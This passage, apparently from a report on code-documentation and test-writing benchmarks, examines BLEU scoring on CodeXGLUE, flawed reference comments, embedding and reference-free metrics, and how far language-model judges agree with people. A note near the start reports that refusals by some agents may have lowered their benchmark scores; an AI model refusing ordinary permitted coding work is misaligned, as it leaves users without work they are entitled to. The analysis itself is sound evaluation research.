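| Fable 5 | Claude Code | 55.60% ± 5.80 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 53.70% ± 5.86 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 50.74% ± 5.91 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 45.90% ± 6.00 | Yes |
| MiniMax M2.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 18.60% ± 5.20 | No |

The note on refusals mentions only Fable 5, but the same mark appears beside Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so refusals may have lowered their scores too.

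The margins of error are probably too small. In its paper, Scale Labs calculated them as if every attempt were independent, but three attempts at the same task are likely to have similar results. If a model always got the same result on all three, Fable 5.1's margin over the 90 tasks would be nearly 10 points. Its lead over Opus 5 is less than five points, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The 16-point gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra is better evidence of a real difference, although the two ran in different harnesses.

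### Why more tests helped on one benchmark but not the other

Writing more tests did not lead to higher scores on SWE Atlas. When Scale Labs first compared models in the same harness, GPT-5.4 had the highest score and wrote the fewest tests. Models that wrote many tests failed the mutation check more often. On TestSuiteBench, by contrast, small suites were one reason agents missed planted faults.

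The tasks explain most of this difference. TestSuiteBench spreads its mutants over a long specification, so an agent needs many tests to reach them. A SWE Atlas request describes a few specific behaviours, and once an agent has tested those, more tests can't raise its score.

The scoring rules add to the effect. On TestSuiteBench, an incorrect test lowers the validity rate, but the suite still gets credit for faults that other tests catch. On SWE Atlas, the whole answer fails if even one listed test still passes after the harness removes the code, so each extra test adds a chance of failure.

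Scale Labs interprets its result as a sign that better models write fewer and more precise tests. That may be true, and developers who asked for five tests would probably be annoyed to receive 30. But a benchmark that penalizes extra tests tends to favour models that write few, so the result is weak evidence about how many tests developers want.

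## CodeXGLUE: scoring descriptions by word overlap

For code summarization, CodeXGLUE scores each generated description by its word overlap with the description the function's developers wrote. This method is practical for tens of thousands of functions, but it can easily score a false description higher than a true one.

### Where the descriptions come from

CodeXGLUE's functions and descriptions come from CodeSearchNet. Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019, *CodeSearchNet Challenge*) originally built this collection to train search engines that find code from a query such as "read JSON data". No large set of real queries matched to code existed, so they used the functions' documentation in place of queries.

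Husain and colleagues took public GitHub projects that at least one other project relied on and extracted about 6.5 million functions in six languages, of which about 2.3 million had documentation. They then prepared the pairs of functions and documentation as follows.

1. They cut each function's documentation to its first paragraph.
2. They dropped pairs whose documentation had fewer than three tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks).
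3. They dropped functions shorter than three lines, functions with "test" in the name, and standard methods such as constructors.
4. They kept only one copy of functions that were nearly identical.

The first step shortened the text to about the length of a search query and was meant to remove detailed discussion of arguments and return values. That makes sense for search, but those details are much of what *PEP 257* recommends for a full docstring, and a model gets no credit for supplying them on CodeXGLUE.

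CodeXGLUE then removed pairs if the code did not parse or if the documentation was empty, was not in English, fell outside the range of 3 to 256 tokens, or contained web links or similar clutter. Besides the training examples, this left about 45,000 pairs for adjusting the models during development and 53,000 for testing.

### The results of 2021

Lu and colleagues trained four models on these pairs. One, Seq2Seq, is an older kind of neural network that reads text one token at a time. The other three are transformers, like today's language models. One of them started from random parameter values, one from RoBERTa, which was trained on ordinary text, and one from CodeBERT, which has 125 million parameters and was trained on code and its documentation. The scores are BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100.

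| Language | Training pairs | Test pairs | Seq2Seq | Transformer | RoBERTa | CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 24,927 | 1,261 | 9.64 | 11.18 | 11.17 | 12.16 |
| JavaScript | 58,025 | 3,291 | 10.21 | 11.59 | 11.90 | 14.90 |
| Go | 167,288 | 8,122 | 13.98 | 16.38 | 17.72 | 18.07 |
| Python | 251,820 | 14,918 | 15.93 | 15.81 | 18.14 | 19.06 |
| Java | 164,923 | 10,955 | 15.09 | 16.26 | 16.47 | 17.65 |
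| PHP | 241,241 | 14,014 | 21.08 | 22.12 | 24.02 | 25.16 |
| Average | | | 14.32 | 15.56 | 16.57 | 17.83 |

The average gives each language equal weight, so one Ruby function affects it about as much as 12 Python functions. CodeBERT scored twice as high in PHP as in Ruby, but the PHP model had almost ten times as many training examples, and PHP developers may word their comments more predictably. The difference therefore doesn't show that PHP code is easier to describe.

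The models also read at most 256 tokens of input. They had to describe a longer function without seeing the end of it.

### How BLEU works

BLEU was originally a measure for machine translation. It starts with four precisions, for sequences of one, two, three and four words:

pₙ = (n-word sequences in the generated text that also occur in the reference) / (all n-word sequences in the generated text)

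A sequence counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so a model can't raise its score by repeating a matching word. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The penalty is needed because a model could otherwise achieve perfect precision by writing only a word or two that it was sure of.

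For short texts the formula has a serious problem. If a description shares no four-word sequence with its reference, p₄ is zero, and so is the whole score. CodeXGLUE's scoring script, *bleu.py*, deals with this by smoothing: it adds 1 to the top and bottom of p₂, p₃ and p₄. It also adds 1 to both lengths in the brevity penalty. If the generated text has c words and the reference has r, then

BP = e^(1 − (r + 1)/(c + 1)) if c is less than r, and 1 otherwise.

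The script computes this score for each description, averages the scores and multiplies by 100. It skips any function that has no entry in the model's output file, so a missing answer doesn't lower the average.

### A false description that beats true ones

Suppose a function adds two integers, and its developer described it as "returns the sum of two numbers". The table shows how the script's rules score five other descriptions. The precisions for sequences of two, three and four words include the smoothing.

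| Generated description | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| returns the difference of two numbers | 5/6 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 1 | 48.5 |
| returns the sum of two numbers and raises an error if either is missing | 6/14 | 6/14 | 5/13 | 4/12 | 1 | 39.2 |
| returns the | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 1/1 | 0.26 | 26.4 |
| adds two integers | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/1 | 0.47 | 22.9 |
| adds two integers and returns their sum | 3/7 | 1/7 | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1 | 21.3 |

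The only false statement scores highest because it differs from the reference in one word, and BLEU gives that word no more weight than "of" or "the".

The second description repeats the reference in full and adds a useful detail (assuming the function does raise that error). It scores lower than the false description because its eight extra words match nothing in the reference.

The fragment "returns the" contains no useful information, yet smoothing makes it outscore both of the true descriptions that begin with "adds". A two-word text has no sequences of three or four words, so the script computes those precisions as (0 + 1)/(0 + 1), the maximum of 1. "Adds two integers" benefits in the same way. Its four precisions multiply to 1/18, the same as those of the false description, so the two scores differ only because of the brevity penalty. With the more usual penalty, which doesn't add 1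 to the lengths, "Adds two integers" would score 17.9 instead of 22.9.

These examples are extreme, and over thousands of functions lucky and unlucky wordings partly cancel out. But averaging doesn't help a model that consistently words its descriptions differently from the references, because the difference lowers its score each time.

### Six versions of BLEU

Published BLEU scores are often not comparable even when they come from the same data. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization*, applied six versions of BLEU from earlier papers to the same generated descriptions of Java methods. The descriptions came from a smaller dataset called TL-CodeSum. These are the results for three of their five models:

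| How the version works | Deepcom | CodeNN | Astattgru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pools all descriptions, no smoothing | 12.14 | 26.04 | 27.11 |
| Averages descriptions, almost no smoothing | 13.74 | 26.32 | 25.87 |
| Averages, adds 1 to p₂, p₃ and p₄ (CodeXGLUE's rule) | 21.18 | 33.07 | 31.98 |
| Averages, adds 1 to all four precisions | 22.26 | 33.78 | 32.64 |
| Averages, smoothing "method 4" in an older software version | 24.46 | 36.50 | 35.77 |
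| Averages, no smoothing, in an older software version | 40.18 | 51.98 | 50.87 |

Deepcom's score more than triples from the first row to the last, on the same output. The ranking of models can change too. Astattgru beats CodeNN in the version that pools all the descriptions, which gives long ones more weight, but loses in the other five.

Some of the differences came from software errors. The last two rows used NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing. In older versions, its unsmoothed BLEU left zero precisions out of the mean, when they should have made the score zero. After NLTK's developers corrected this, CodeNN's score fell from 51.98 to 26.32. The method 4 score rose from 36.50 to 42.39 in one release and fell to 28.35 in the next. In the faulty release, a precision could exceed 700%. Ensheng Shi and colleagues found the fault in method 4 and supplied the correction.

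They also found papers that compared their own scores with scores copied from earlier work, even though the earlier work had used a different version of BLEU. A lead of one or two points is meaningless unless the same script produced both scores.

Absolute scores are no easier to interpret. A Google guide for translation describes scores from 10 to 19 as "hard to get the gist" and scores from 40 to 50 as "high quality translations". By that guide, most of CodeBERT's descriptions in 2021 would have been barely intelligible. The guide would also rate "returns the difference of two numbers" as a high-quality description of a function that adds, even though the description is wrong.

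### Faults in the reference descriptions

BLEU treats the developer's comment as the right answer, but nobody checked the comments in CodeSearchNet one by one. Husain and colleagues call the data "quite noisy" and acknowledge that some comments are outdated. If a developer changed what a function returns but left the old comment in place, a model that correctly described the new behaviour would lose points.

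*Are We Building on the Rock?* (Lin Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that detects 12 kinds of defect in datasets that pair code with comments. It flagged 37.2% of CodeSearchNet's 496,688 Java pairs. The most common defect, in 24.4% of pairs, was leftover formatting code or web addresses. One reference reads "p builds the jaspic application context p", where each "p" is left over from an HTML paragraph tag. Another 7.8% contained only part of a sentence, and 7.8% were fragments of comments in other languages.

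Other references are grammatical but don't describe the code. For a method called `isDue`, the comment reads "Do we need to show the upgrade wizard prompt?" A developer who knows the program would understand this, but it explains why the method exists, and a model that wrote "returns whether the upgrade is due" would score poorly against it. Some comments only repeat the function's name.

These figures describe CodeSearchNet before Lu and colleagues filtered it. CodeXGLUE has only 181,061 Java pairs, so its rules must have removed many of the defective ones, especially those with web links or foreign text. But none of the four rules would catch a question, a sentence cut off in the middle or an outdated comment.

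The defects affect what models learn as well as how they score. Lin Shi and colleagues trained three older models on both the original Java data and a cleaned version, and tested them on cleaned references each time. Training on the cleaned data raised the models' scores from 3.42 to 4.96, from 3.02 to 3.87 and from 2.64 to 4.56. Removing the same number of pairs at random produced no such gain. Some of the improvement probably came because the models stopped copying stray tags into their descriptions.

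Their tool checks for defects of form, so it can't detect whether a comment is true. *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (2025) used a trained classifier to look for comments that contradict their code. The classifier flagged 15.05% of the human references but at most 4% of the comments from each of six language models. It can make mistakes, and it may miss more contradictions in comments that stay close to the wording of the code, as models' comments often do. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the model is usually wrong when its comment differs from the reference.

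CodeSearchNet removes duplicates and keeps all the functions from one project in the same part of the data, which avoids a fault of rival datasets. About 20% of the code in TL-CodeSum was duplicated exactly, so a model could score well by reproducing the comment from a copy in its training data. When Ensheng Shi and colleagues removed the duplicates from the test data, Deepcom's pooled score fell from 12.14 to 4.03.

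### One reference and one function

BLEU and CodeXGLUE's script both allow several references for each text, but the benchmark supplies only one. If it had "adds two integers" as a second reference for the example function, a model that wrote those words would score 100 instead of 22.9. *Do Automatic Comment Generation Techniques Fall Short?* (2025) also argues that a reference is only one possible way to describe the code, and that a better comment may score lower if the reference is poor.

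Another problem, which more references would not solve, is that the model sees only the function. Suppose the developers of the cinema program described `ticket_price` as "Price shown on the booking page". They know this because they know which code calls the function. The model can't learn it from the function's six lines, however well it understands them.

Giving models more of the project has had mixed results. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026), a review of 29 studies, describes an experiment that added 12, 25 or 50 pieces of code from the same repository to the prompt. The added code made no significant difference by itself, but helped when the prompt also contained example descriptions. *Enhancing Neural Code Representation with Additional Context* (2025) gave models the history of changes to the code. BLEU rose by about 1% to 3% for small models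 trained for the task, but fell for most of the large models.

Small gains in BLEU from adding context are weak evidence that context is useless. If the reference description omits how the rest of the program uses a function, a generated description that explains this use will match fewer of the reference's words.

### How much the function's name gives away

Developers often name a function after what it does and then write a comment that restates the name as a sentence. Husain and colleagues had noticed that the same person often writes the code and its documentation at the same time, with the same vocabulary. A model could therefore score well by turning `get_vid_from_url` into "get the video from a URL" without using the function's body.

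Haldar and Hockenmaier (2024), in *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization*, tested how far this goes on CodeXGLUE's Python functions. They altered the functions in four ways:

- They replaced each letter of the name with the next one in the alphabet, which turns `get_vid_from_url` into `hfu_wje_gspn_vsm`.
- They replaced the name with that of an unrelated function, such as `train`.
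- They removed keywords, operators and punctuation, which left the words but not the logic.
- They removed everything except the first line, which contains the function's name and arguments.

CodeT5, a small model with 220 million parameters, had trained on the benchmark's original data. The larger models saw ten examples in the prompt. These are the BLEU scores:

| What the model saw | CodeT5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 2 (70B) |
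|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original function | 17.66 | 19.23 | 22.36 | 22.41 |
| Scrambled name | 11.59 | 18.72 | 20.09 | 21.25 |
| Another function's name | 11.34 | 15.69 | 19.53 | 21.23 |
| Words without logic | 13.96 | 11.92 | 15.11 | 18.42 |
| First line only | 13.94 | 11.90 | 14.93 | 18.16 |

(Haldar and Hockenmaier used NLTK's method 4, so these scores are not comparable with those from 2021.)

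The larger Llama 2 achieved 81% of its full-function score when given only the first line of each function. A model can therefore get most of its score without seeing what a function does, so a good score on this benchmark is poor evidence that the model understood the code.

The larger models used the code when they had it. A misleading function name lowered the larger Llama 2's score by only about one point, but lowered CodeT5's by more than six. CodeT5 scored higher with only the first line than with a complete function under the wrong name. Training it on functions with wrong names raised its score from 11.34 to 13.12, still well below the original 17.66. The larger models also sometimes described what the wrong name suggested instead of what the code did.

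Haldar and Hockenmaier also measured what share of each reference's tokens appeared in the code. BLEU generally rose with this share, though less steeply for Llama 2 than for CodeT5. When the reference shared no tokens with the code, half of the generated descriptions scored zero. Functions with no shared tokens arguably need documentation most, because their code doesn't contain the words that explain it.

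### When a better writer gets a lower score

A model trained on CodeXGLUE learns how its reference descriptions are worded, including their usual length and common phrases. A general-purpose model given only an instruction lacks this information. Xu, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *A Prompt Learning Framework for Source Code Summarization*, compared the two kinds of model on CodeXGLUE's Java functions. They also used SentenceBERT, which converts two texts into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are in meaning.

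| Model | BLEU | SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters, trained on the benchmark | 19.12 | 59.85 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), ten examples in the prompt | 14.68 | 59.89 |
| ChatGPT, asked for a short comment in one sentence | 9.57 | 54.11 |
| ChatGPT, asked to describe the code's purpose in simple English | 3.39 | 49.48 |

With ten examples, ChatGPT's descriptions were as close in meaning to the references as the small trained model's, as measured by SentenceBERT, but their BLEU score was more than four points lower. The gap is therefore probably due to wording. Like BLEU, SentenceBERT compares descriptions only with the reference, so any error in the reference would also affect its scores.

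The prompt made an even larger difference. With the same model and functions, ChatGPT scored nearly three times as high when the prompt asked for one short sentence. Farjana and colleagues similarly report that adding a single example to the prompt raised the best BLEU score from 12.81 to 20.63. One example shows the model the expected length and style, though it can't teach it much about programming.

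Other studies have found the same pattern with newer models. In *Enhancing Neural Code Representation with Additional Context*, small trained models scored between about 16 and 20 without extra context, while large language models scored between about 2 and 4. Further training barely changed the large models' scores. Since it helped considerably in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, something about the set-up may also have kept these scores low. *Leveraging Design-Aware Context in Large Language Models for Code Comment Generation* (2025) attributes its low BLEU scores to models writing longer and more detailed comments than people do.

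A developer may well prefer one clear sentence to a paragraph, but BLEU also penalizes obvious improvements. In *On the Quality of AI-Generated Source Code Comments* (2024), human assessors considered 22.43% of the generated comments better than the originals, and one of these had a BLEU score of only 7.21.

### What researchers use CodeXGLUE for now

CodeXGLUE remains a common source of training data. *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Fine-Tuning in Code-Related Tasks* (2026) trained models on its 251,820 Python pairs but tested them on 100 long functions from the CoderEval benchmark. The researchers chose long functions because summaries are most valuable for complex code. CoderEval's references have more structure and detail than CodeXGLUE's single sentences, so the researchers simplified them before scoring, since no model trained on CodeXGLUE would produce the extra parts.

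That is fair for their purpose, which was to compare ways of training the same models on the same data. BLEU is most useful in such comparisons because every model has had the same chance to learn the references' style. But it also means the 2019 decision to keep only the first paragraph still limits what counts as a good description, even on a test set that originally required more.

BLEU is also still widely used. Farjana and colleagues found that most of the studies in their review relied on measures of word overlap. *Transformer-Assisted LLM-Based Source Code Summarisation* (2026) reports smoothed BLEU and other scores for four language models on its own dataset. Asking for shorter answers improved every score for every model. A team can therefore raise a model's BLEU score by changing the length of its output, without improving its understanding of the code.

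Some researchers have stopped comparing descriptions with references. *TREAT* (2025) uses GPT-4o to grade them instead, and it gave GPT-5's descriptions 98.4% and human-written ones 44.6%. GPT-4o may favour text that resembles its own, so the true gap could be much smaller. But human raters in *Source Code Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) were also unimpressed by the reference descriptions in three datasets. If the references are mediocre, a model that writes better descriptions loses points for word overlap.

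## Do documentation scores agree with human readers?

A documentation score could agree with people by ranking systems in the same order as they do, grading each description as they would, or being higher for descriptions that help them work with the code. The evidence for agreement is best for ranking systems, more mixed for grading single descriptions, and very limited for whether higher-scoring descriptions are more helpful.

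### How researchers measure agreement

Most studies ask people to rate descriptions on several criteria. Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova (2021), in *Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks*, used three: content adequacy (whether a description contains the information needed to understand the code), conciseness (whether it avoids unnecessary information) and fluency (how smoothly it reads). "Adds two numbers" is concise and fluent, but it is not an adequate description of a function that subtracts them.

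A score can't agree closely with people who don't agree with each other. A common measure of agreement among raters is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. If one rater always gives a point more than another, alpha falls even though both rank the descriptions in the same order. A rank correlation is unaffected because it compares only the order.

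Agreement also depends on whether a study compares single descriptions or whole systems. Suppose each of a judge's grades is off by a random amount, typically about one point out of five. A single grade is then nearly useless. But random errors partly cancel out, so the average over 900 descriptions would be off by only about 1/√900, or 0.03 points. The judge could easily rank two systems 0.3 points apart. Averaging doesn't remove errors that always favour the same system, such as a preference for long descriptions.

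BLEU is meant for comparing whole systems. *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (Haque, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of earlier research in which BLEU correlated with human judgements of systems but not of single texts.

### How big a lead has to be

Roy and colleagues tested whether higher scores on BLEU or similar metrics mean that people find the descriptions better. They recruited 226 researchers and practitioners and showed each one up to six Java methods. Each method had six descriptions, one by the original developer and five by different summarization systems, and participants didn't know which was which. The participants completed 6,253 evaluations.

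When two systems were less than 2 points apart on a score, the higher score did not reliably mean better descriptions. At differences of 2 to 5 points, some scores became reliable, including METEOR and chrF. METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, while chrF compares sequences of characters. BLEU calculated over a whole test set was still unreliable in that range.

These thresholds cast doubt on some of the CodeXGLUE results from 2021. CodeBERT beat RoBERTa, and RoBERTa beat a transformer trained from scratch, each by less than 2 BLEU points. CodeBERT's lead over the oldest model, Seq2Seq, was 3.51 points, which is also in the range where BLEU was unreliable. CodeXGLUE uses a different version of BLEU, so the thresholds may not carry over exactly, but readers might not have noticed the improvements.

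The ratings were noisy. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, calculated an alpha of only about 0.2 for content adequacy in this dataset. Each description had fewer than three ratings on average, so the data are much better for comparing systems than for judging a particular description. The systems are also old. The newest dates from 2020, and some descriptions contain placeholders for words the system didn't know.

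### Comparing meanings instead of words

BLEU gives no credit for synonyms. Scores such as SentenceBERT are meant to fix this by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model produces from each text.

Haque and colleagues hired 30 professional programmers, with an average of 9.3 years of Java experience, to find out which scores best match people's sense of similarity. Each programmer rated descriptions of 210 methods, which took about three and a half hours. For each method, they saw either the developer's comment or one generated by an older neural network, and rated its accuracy, completeness and conciseness. They then saw the other description and rated how similar the two were.

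SentenceBERT embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.82 with programmers' similarity ratings, compared with 0.72 for BLEU. These correlations are over single descriptions, so SentenceBERT is the better choice for judging whether two short descriptions mean the same thing. The correlations fall short of 1 partly because the raters disagreed. Two programmers gave the same rating only 46% of the time, although they were usually within one step of each other on the four-step scale.

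Similarity to the developer's comment is not the same as quality. The programmers rated the developers' own comments as less accurate than the generated ones, though more complete. In one example, raters considered the generated description more accurate and the developer's comment more complete. The generated description said only that the method builds a query from a string, while the developer's comment specified a spatial query in the syntax of a particular plugin.

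### SIDE: comparing the description with the code

*Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (Mastropaolo, Ciniselli and colleagues, 2023) introduced SIDE, a score that does not use the reference. SIDE embeds the code and the description with a small language model, MPNet, and measures how close the two embeddings are on a scale from −1 to 1.

Mastropaolo and colleagues trained the model to match code with suitable descriptions, using the 164,923 Java training pairs from CodeXGLUE. Training moved each method's embedding closer to the developer's comment for that method and further from a comment for another method. They also used some harder examples of unsuitable descriptions, which were comments from inside the method that described less than a quarter of its statements. Including these made almost no difference to the results.

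They then tested SIDE and 39 other scores on 5,201 of the evaluations that Roy and colleagues had collected, leaving out those of the developers' comments. After removing redundant scores, they estimated how much each of the remaining ten predicts the human rating when the others stay the same. These are some of the results for content adequacy:

| Score | What it compares the description with | Odds ratio |
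|---|---|---|
| SIDE | Code | 1.63 |
| Share of the description's words that appear in the code | Code | 1.37 |
| CodeT5+ embeddings | Code | 1.14 |
| SentenceBERT embeddings | Reference | 1.11 |
| ROUGE-1 precision (shared single words) | Reference | 1.09 |
| BLEU-1 (shared single words) | Reference | 0.97, not significant |

The scores and ratings here both range from 0 to 5. An odds ratio of 1.63 means that one more point on SIDE would raise a description's chance of being rated above a given level from 50% to about 62%. One more point on SentenceBERT would raise it from 50% to about 53%. ROUGE-1 precision and BLEU-1 measure nearly the same thing, so their separate figures mean little, but neither adds much.

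In one case, a generated description was identical to the developer's comment, so it got the maximum on every reference-based score, but people rated it poorly and SIDE gave it 0.15. In another, the developer had written only that the method was not yet documented. The generated description scored badly against that reference, but raters judged it good and SIDE gave it a high score. SIDE was sometimes wrong too. For example, it gave 0.87 to a description that was correct but too generic to be useful.

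The second-best predictor is a count of words copied from the code. This may be true only of the old systems, whose descriptions probably went wrong most often when they used words that weren't in the code. SIDE's training also did little to prepare it to detect small errors. The unsuitable comments in its training data described another method or only part of the right one, so the model wasn't trained to reject a description with "difference" in place of "sum".

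### Language models as judges

A more flexible alternative is to ask a language model to rate the documentation, as one would ask a person. *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* (2025) proposes using this rating as a metric. The model can use both the code and the reference, or work without the reference, in which case it can also look for poor documentation written by people.

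Crupi and colleagues tested language models as judges of code descriptions. They chose 198 long Java and Python functions, because a good description matters most for long functions, and collected descriptions from the original developers and from five language models. After removing a few empty descriptions, they had 1,163. Nine people with computing degrees rated these from 1 to 5 on three criteria, with three people rating each description. The same five models then rated all the descriptions, including their own.

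GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha among the human raters, and between each of two models and the median human rating.

| Criterion | Language | Among people | GPT-4-turbo and people | GPT-3.5-turbo and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy | Java | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Content adequacy | Python | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Conciseness | Java | 0.58 | 0.40 | −0.23 |
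| Conciseness | Python | 0.57 | 0.36 | −0.37 |
| Fluency and understandability | Java | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Fluency and understandability | Python | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

GPT-4-turbo came close to the level of agreement among human raters only on the adequacy of Python descriptions. Even that comparison slightly favors GPT-4-turbo, because it uses the median of three ratings, which is steadier than the single ratings used to calculate the human raters' alpha. The three CodeLlama models were useless as judges. The smallest gave nearly every description a 4 for adequacy.

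People agreed well with one another after reading detailed guidelines on what each rating meant. Giving GPT-4-turbo the same guidelines reduced its agreement with the human raters on every criterion in both languages. For the conciseness of Python descriptions, alpha fell from 0.36 to 0.03. A rubric that helps people grade consistently may therefore not help a model, so researchers have to test the exact prompt they plan to use.

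### Good rankings from poor grades

GPT-3.5-turbo was a poor judge of single descriptions, but it ranked the systems almost as people did. These are the average ratings for the adequacy of the Java descriptions:

| Who wrote the descriptions | People | GPT-4-turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 4.68 | 4.81 | 4.98 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.11 | 4.51 | 4.84 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 3.80 | 4.00 | 4.80 |
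| CodeLlama 13B | 3.68 | 3.81 | 4.72 |
| Original developers | 2.97 | 3.26 | 3.75 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 2.88 | 3.51 | 4.46 |

Both judges put 14 of the 15 pairs in the same order as people did. The only pair they reversed was the last two, which people had rated almost equally. GPT-3.5-turbo's alpha is low partly because it gave higher scores than people did, which raised all the averages without changing their order much.

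The ranking task was easy, though, because the models being compared ranged from a small one to one of the best available at the time. GPT-3.5-turbo scored its own descriptions and those of the two larger CodeLlama models within 0.12 points of each other, so it could easily misrank similar models on a leaderboard.

Even GPT-4-turbo was not reliable on every criterion. People ranked CodeLlama 34B's Java descriptions second for fluency, almost level with the best, but GPT-4-turbo's ratings put them fifth. GPT-4-turbo also overrated the adequacy of the weakest model's descriptions by 0.63 points but overrated its own by only 0.13, which makes weak systems look closer to strong ones than they are.

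Crupi and colleagues found no sign that GPT-4-turbo favoured its own descriptions when it acted as a judge. People also strongly preferred its descriptions to the developers'. In *TREAT*, GPT-4o rated GPT-5's descriptions far above human-written ones, and these findings make that result somewhat more credible.

The criteria probably contributed to the developers' low ratings. The judges' prompt defined adequacy as covering everything a reader can infer from the code. A one-sentence comment that explains why a function exists would score poorly under that definition, even if a colleague would find it more useful than a full account of what the code does.

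The same study gives a reason to doubt that judges can detect false descriptions. When GPT-4-turbo was asked whether Java functions met their specifications, it accepted half of the incorrect ones. Checking a description against code is similar, because the judge has to work out what the code does. Newer models are much better at this, but a judge can agree closely with people on average and still miss the rare description with one wrong word.

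### A newer judge with a long rubric

*Standards-Guided and Dependency-Aware Code-Level Documentation Generation* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer judge on longer documentation. Its system, CodeDoc, uses GPT-5-mini to document each function and class in a Python project. The model grades its own text against a rubric based on international documentation standards, then revises the text once using that feedback.

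As a check on the judge, three graduate students rated documentation for 15 functions each from Flask, NumPy and PyTorch. For each function, they rated the documentation written by CodeDoc and by an older tool, RepoAgent, without knowing which was which. They used eight of the rubric's criteria, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Documentation | Students | GPT-5-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
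| CodeDoc | 3.61 | 3.79 | 3.63 |
| RepoAgent | 3.09 | 3.24 | 3.11 |
| Difference | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Over the 45 pairs, GPT-5-mini's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the students' average scores. This is good evidence that its scores distinguish better documentation from worse by this rubric's standards. GPT-5-mini's scores were 0.15 to 0.18 points higher than the students', while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were only 0.02 points higher.

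Agreement on the order of the two systems is much weaker evidence, because a judge choosing at random would get the order right half the time. CodeDoc also had an advantage over RepoAgent, because the rubric used for grading had guided its writing and revision. The students used part of that rubric too, so their ratings confirm that CodeDoc's documentation meets the rubric's standards better, but not that developers would find it more useful.

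In another test, Han and colleagues hid 20%, 40% or 60% of the text in official PyTorch documentation. The judge's scores fell each time, so it can detect missing information. Han and colleagues did not test whether it also detects inserted false statements, which would have been more useful for anyone worried about plausible errors.

Some researchers use judges without checking them against people. In *LLM-Based Code Documentation Generation and Multi-Judge Evaluation*, Ghrab, Dhieb and colleagues (2026) had four models grade documentation written by eight models from the same four families, and they report no human ratings. Their formula also multiplies the combined grade by a factor that depends on average section length and favors sections of 100 to 200 words. With a combined grade of 0.75 out of 1, documentation averaging 150 words per section scores 4.6 out of 5, while documentation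 averaging 40 words scores 3.1. Using several judges can reduce the effect of any one model's quirks, but it can't show whether readers also prefer sections of 100 to 200 words.

### Where judges and developers differ

Judges can share a bias, and averaging their grades doesn't remove it. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges against choices developers had made between two AI responses while programming. The responses were code completions, edits and chat answers, so the study is only indirect evidence about documentation.

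The best judges matched the developers' choices 68% of the time for completions, 56% for edits and 67% for chat, where guessing would give 50%. On a small sample, the majority vote of a group of human annotators matched the original developer's choice between 67% and 83% of the time.

Those figures for the judges count only cases in which a judge picked the same response after the two swapped places, and many judges often did not. The judge with the best result for chat, a version of Atla Selene, gave a valid and consistent answer in only about 36% of cases. Crupi and colleagues avoided this problem by showing their judges one description at a time.

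In chat, judges preferred longer explanations of code and developers preferred shorter ones. If this carries over to documentation, judges would reward unneeded length, whereas BLEU penalizes useful detail that the reference lacks. A company that tuned its model to score well with such a judge could end up with documentation longer than developers want to read.

### Do better ratings mean better work?

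A developer may like a description that doesn't help with their task. To measure directly how much documentation helps, researchers have to give people tasks and vary the documentation. Stapleton, Gambhir and colleagues did this with 45 students and professional developers in *A Human Study of Comprehension and Code Summarization* (2020).

Each participant saw ten Java methods, each randomly paired with either the developer's summary or one from a neural network. They answered three questions about each method's code, such as what would happen if a certain value changed. Four raters graded the answers from 1 to 5. Participants also rated the summaries and completed a programming task.

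Participants' answers scored an average of 3.52 with human-written summaries and 3.40 with generated ones, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.029). The time they took did not differ significantly, and neither did their ratings of the two kinds of summary. Their ratings of a summary did not correlate with how well they answered, and neither did its BLEU or ROUGE scores, which both measure word overlap.

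This is evidence against assuming that the descriptions people prefer also help them, but not strong evidence that preference and usefulness are unrelated. Participants could read the full code, so a one-sentence summary had little room to help. For example, one question was about what would happen if a method read its data in pieces half the size, which neither summary of that method covered. The significance test also treated 1,100 answers as independent, although they came from only 45 people, so the advantage of human-written summaries is less certain than the p-value suggests.

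The experiment had no group without summaries, so it can't show whether either kind of summary was better than none. The network was also much weaker than current language models. One of its summaries reads "sorts the receiver according to the order of the order by the". People rated GPT-4-turbo's descriptions highly in 2025, so repeating the experiment with a current model might well favour generated summaries.

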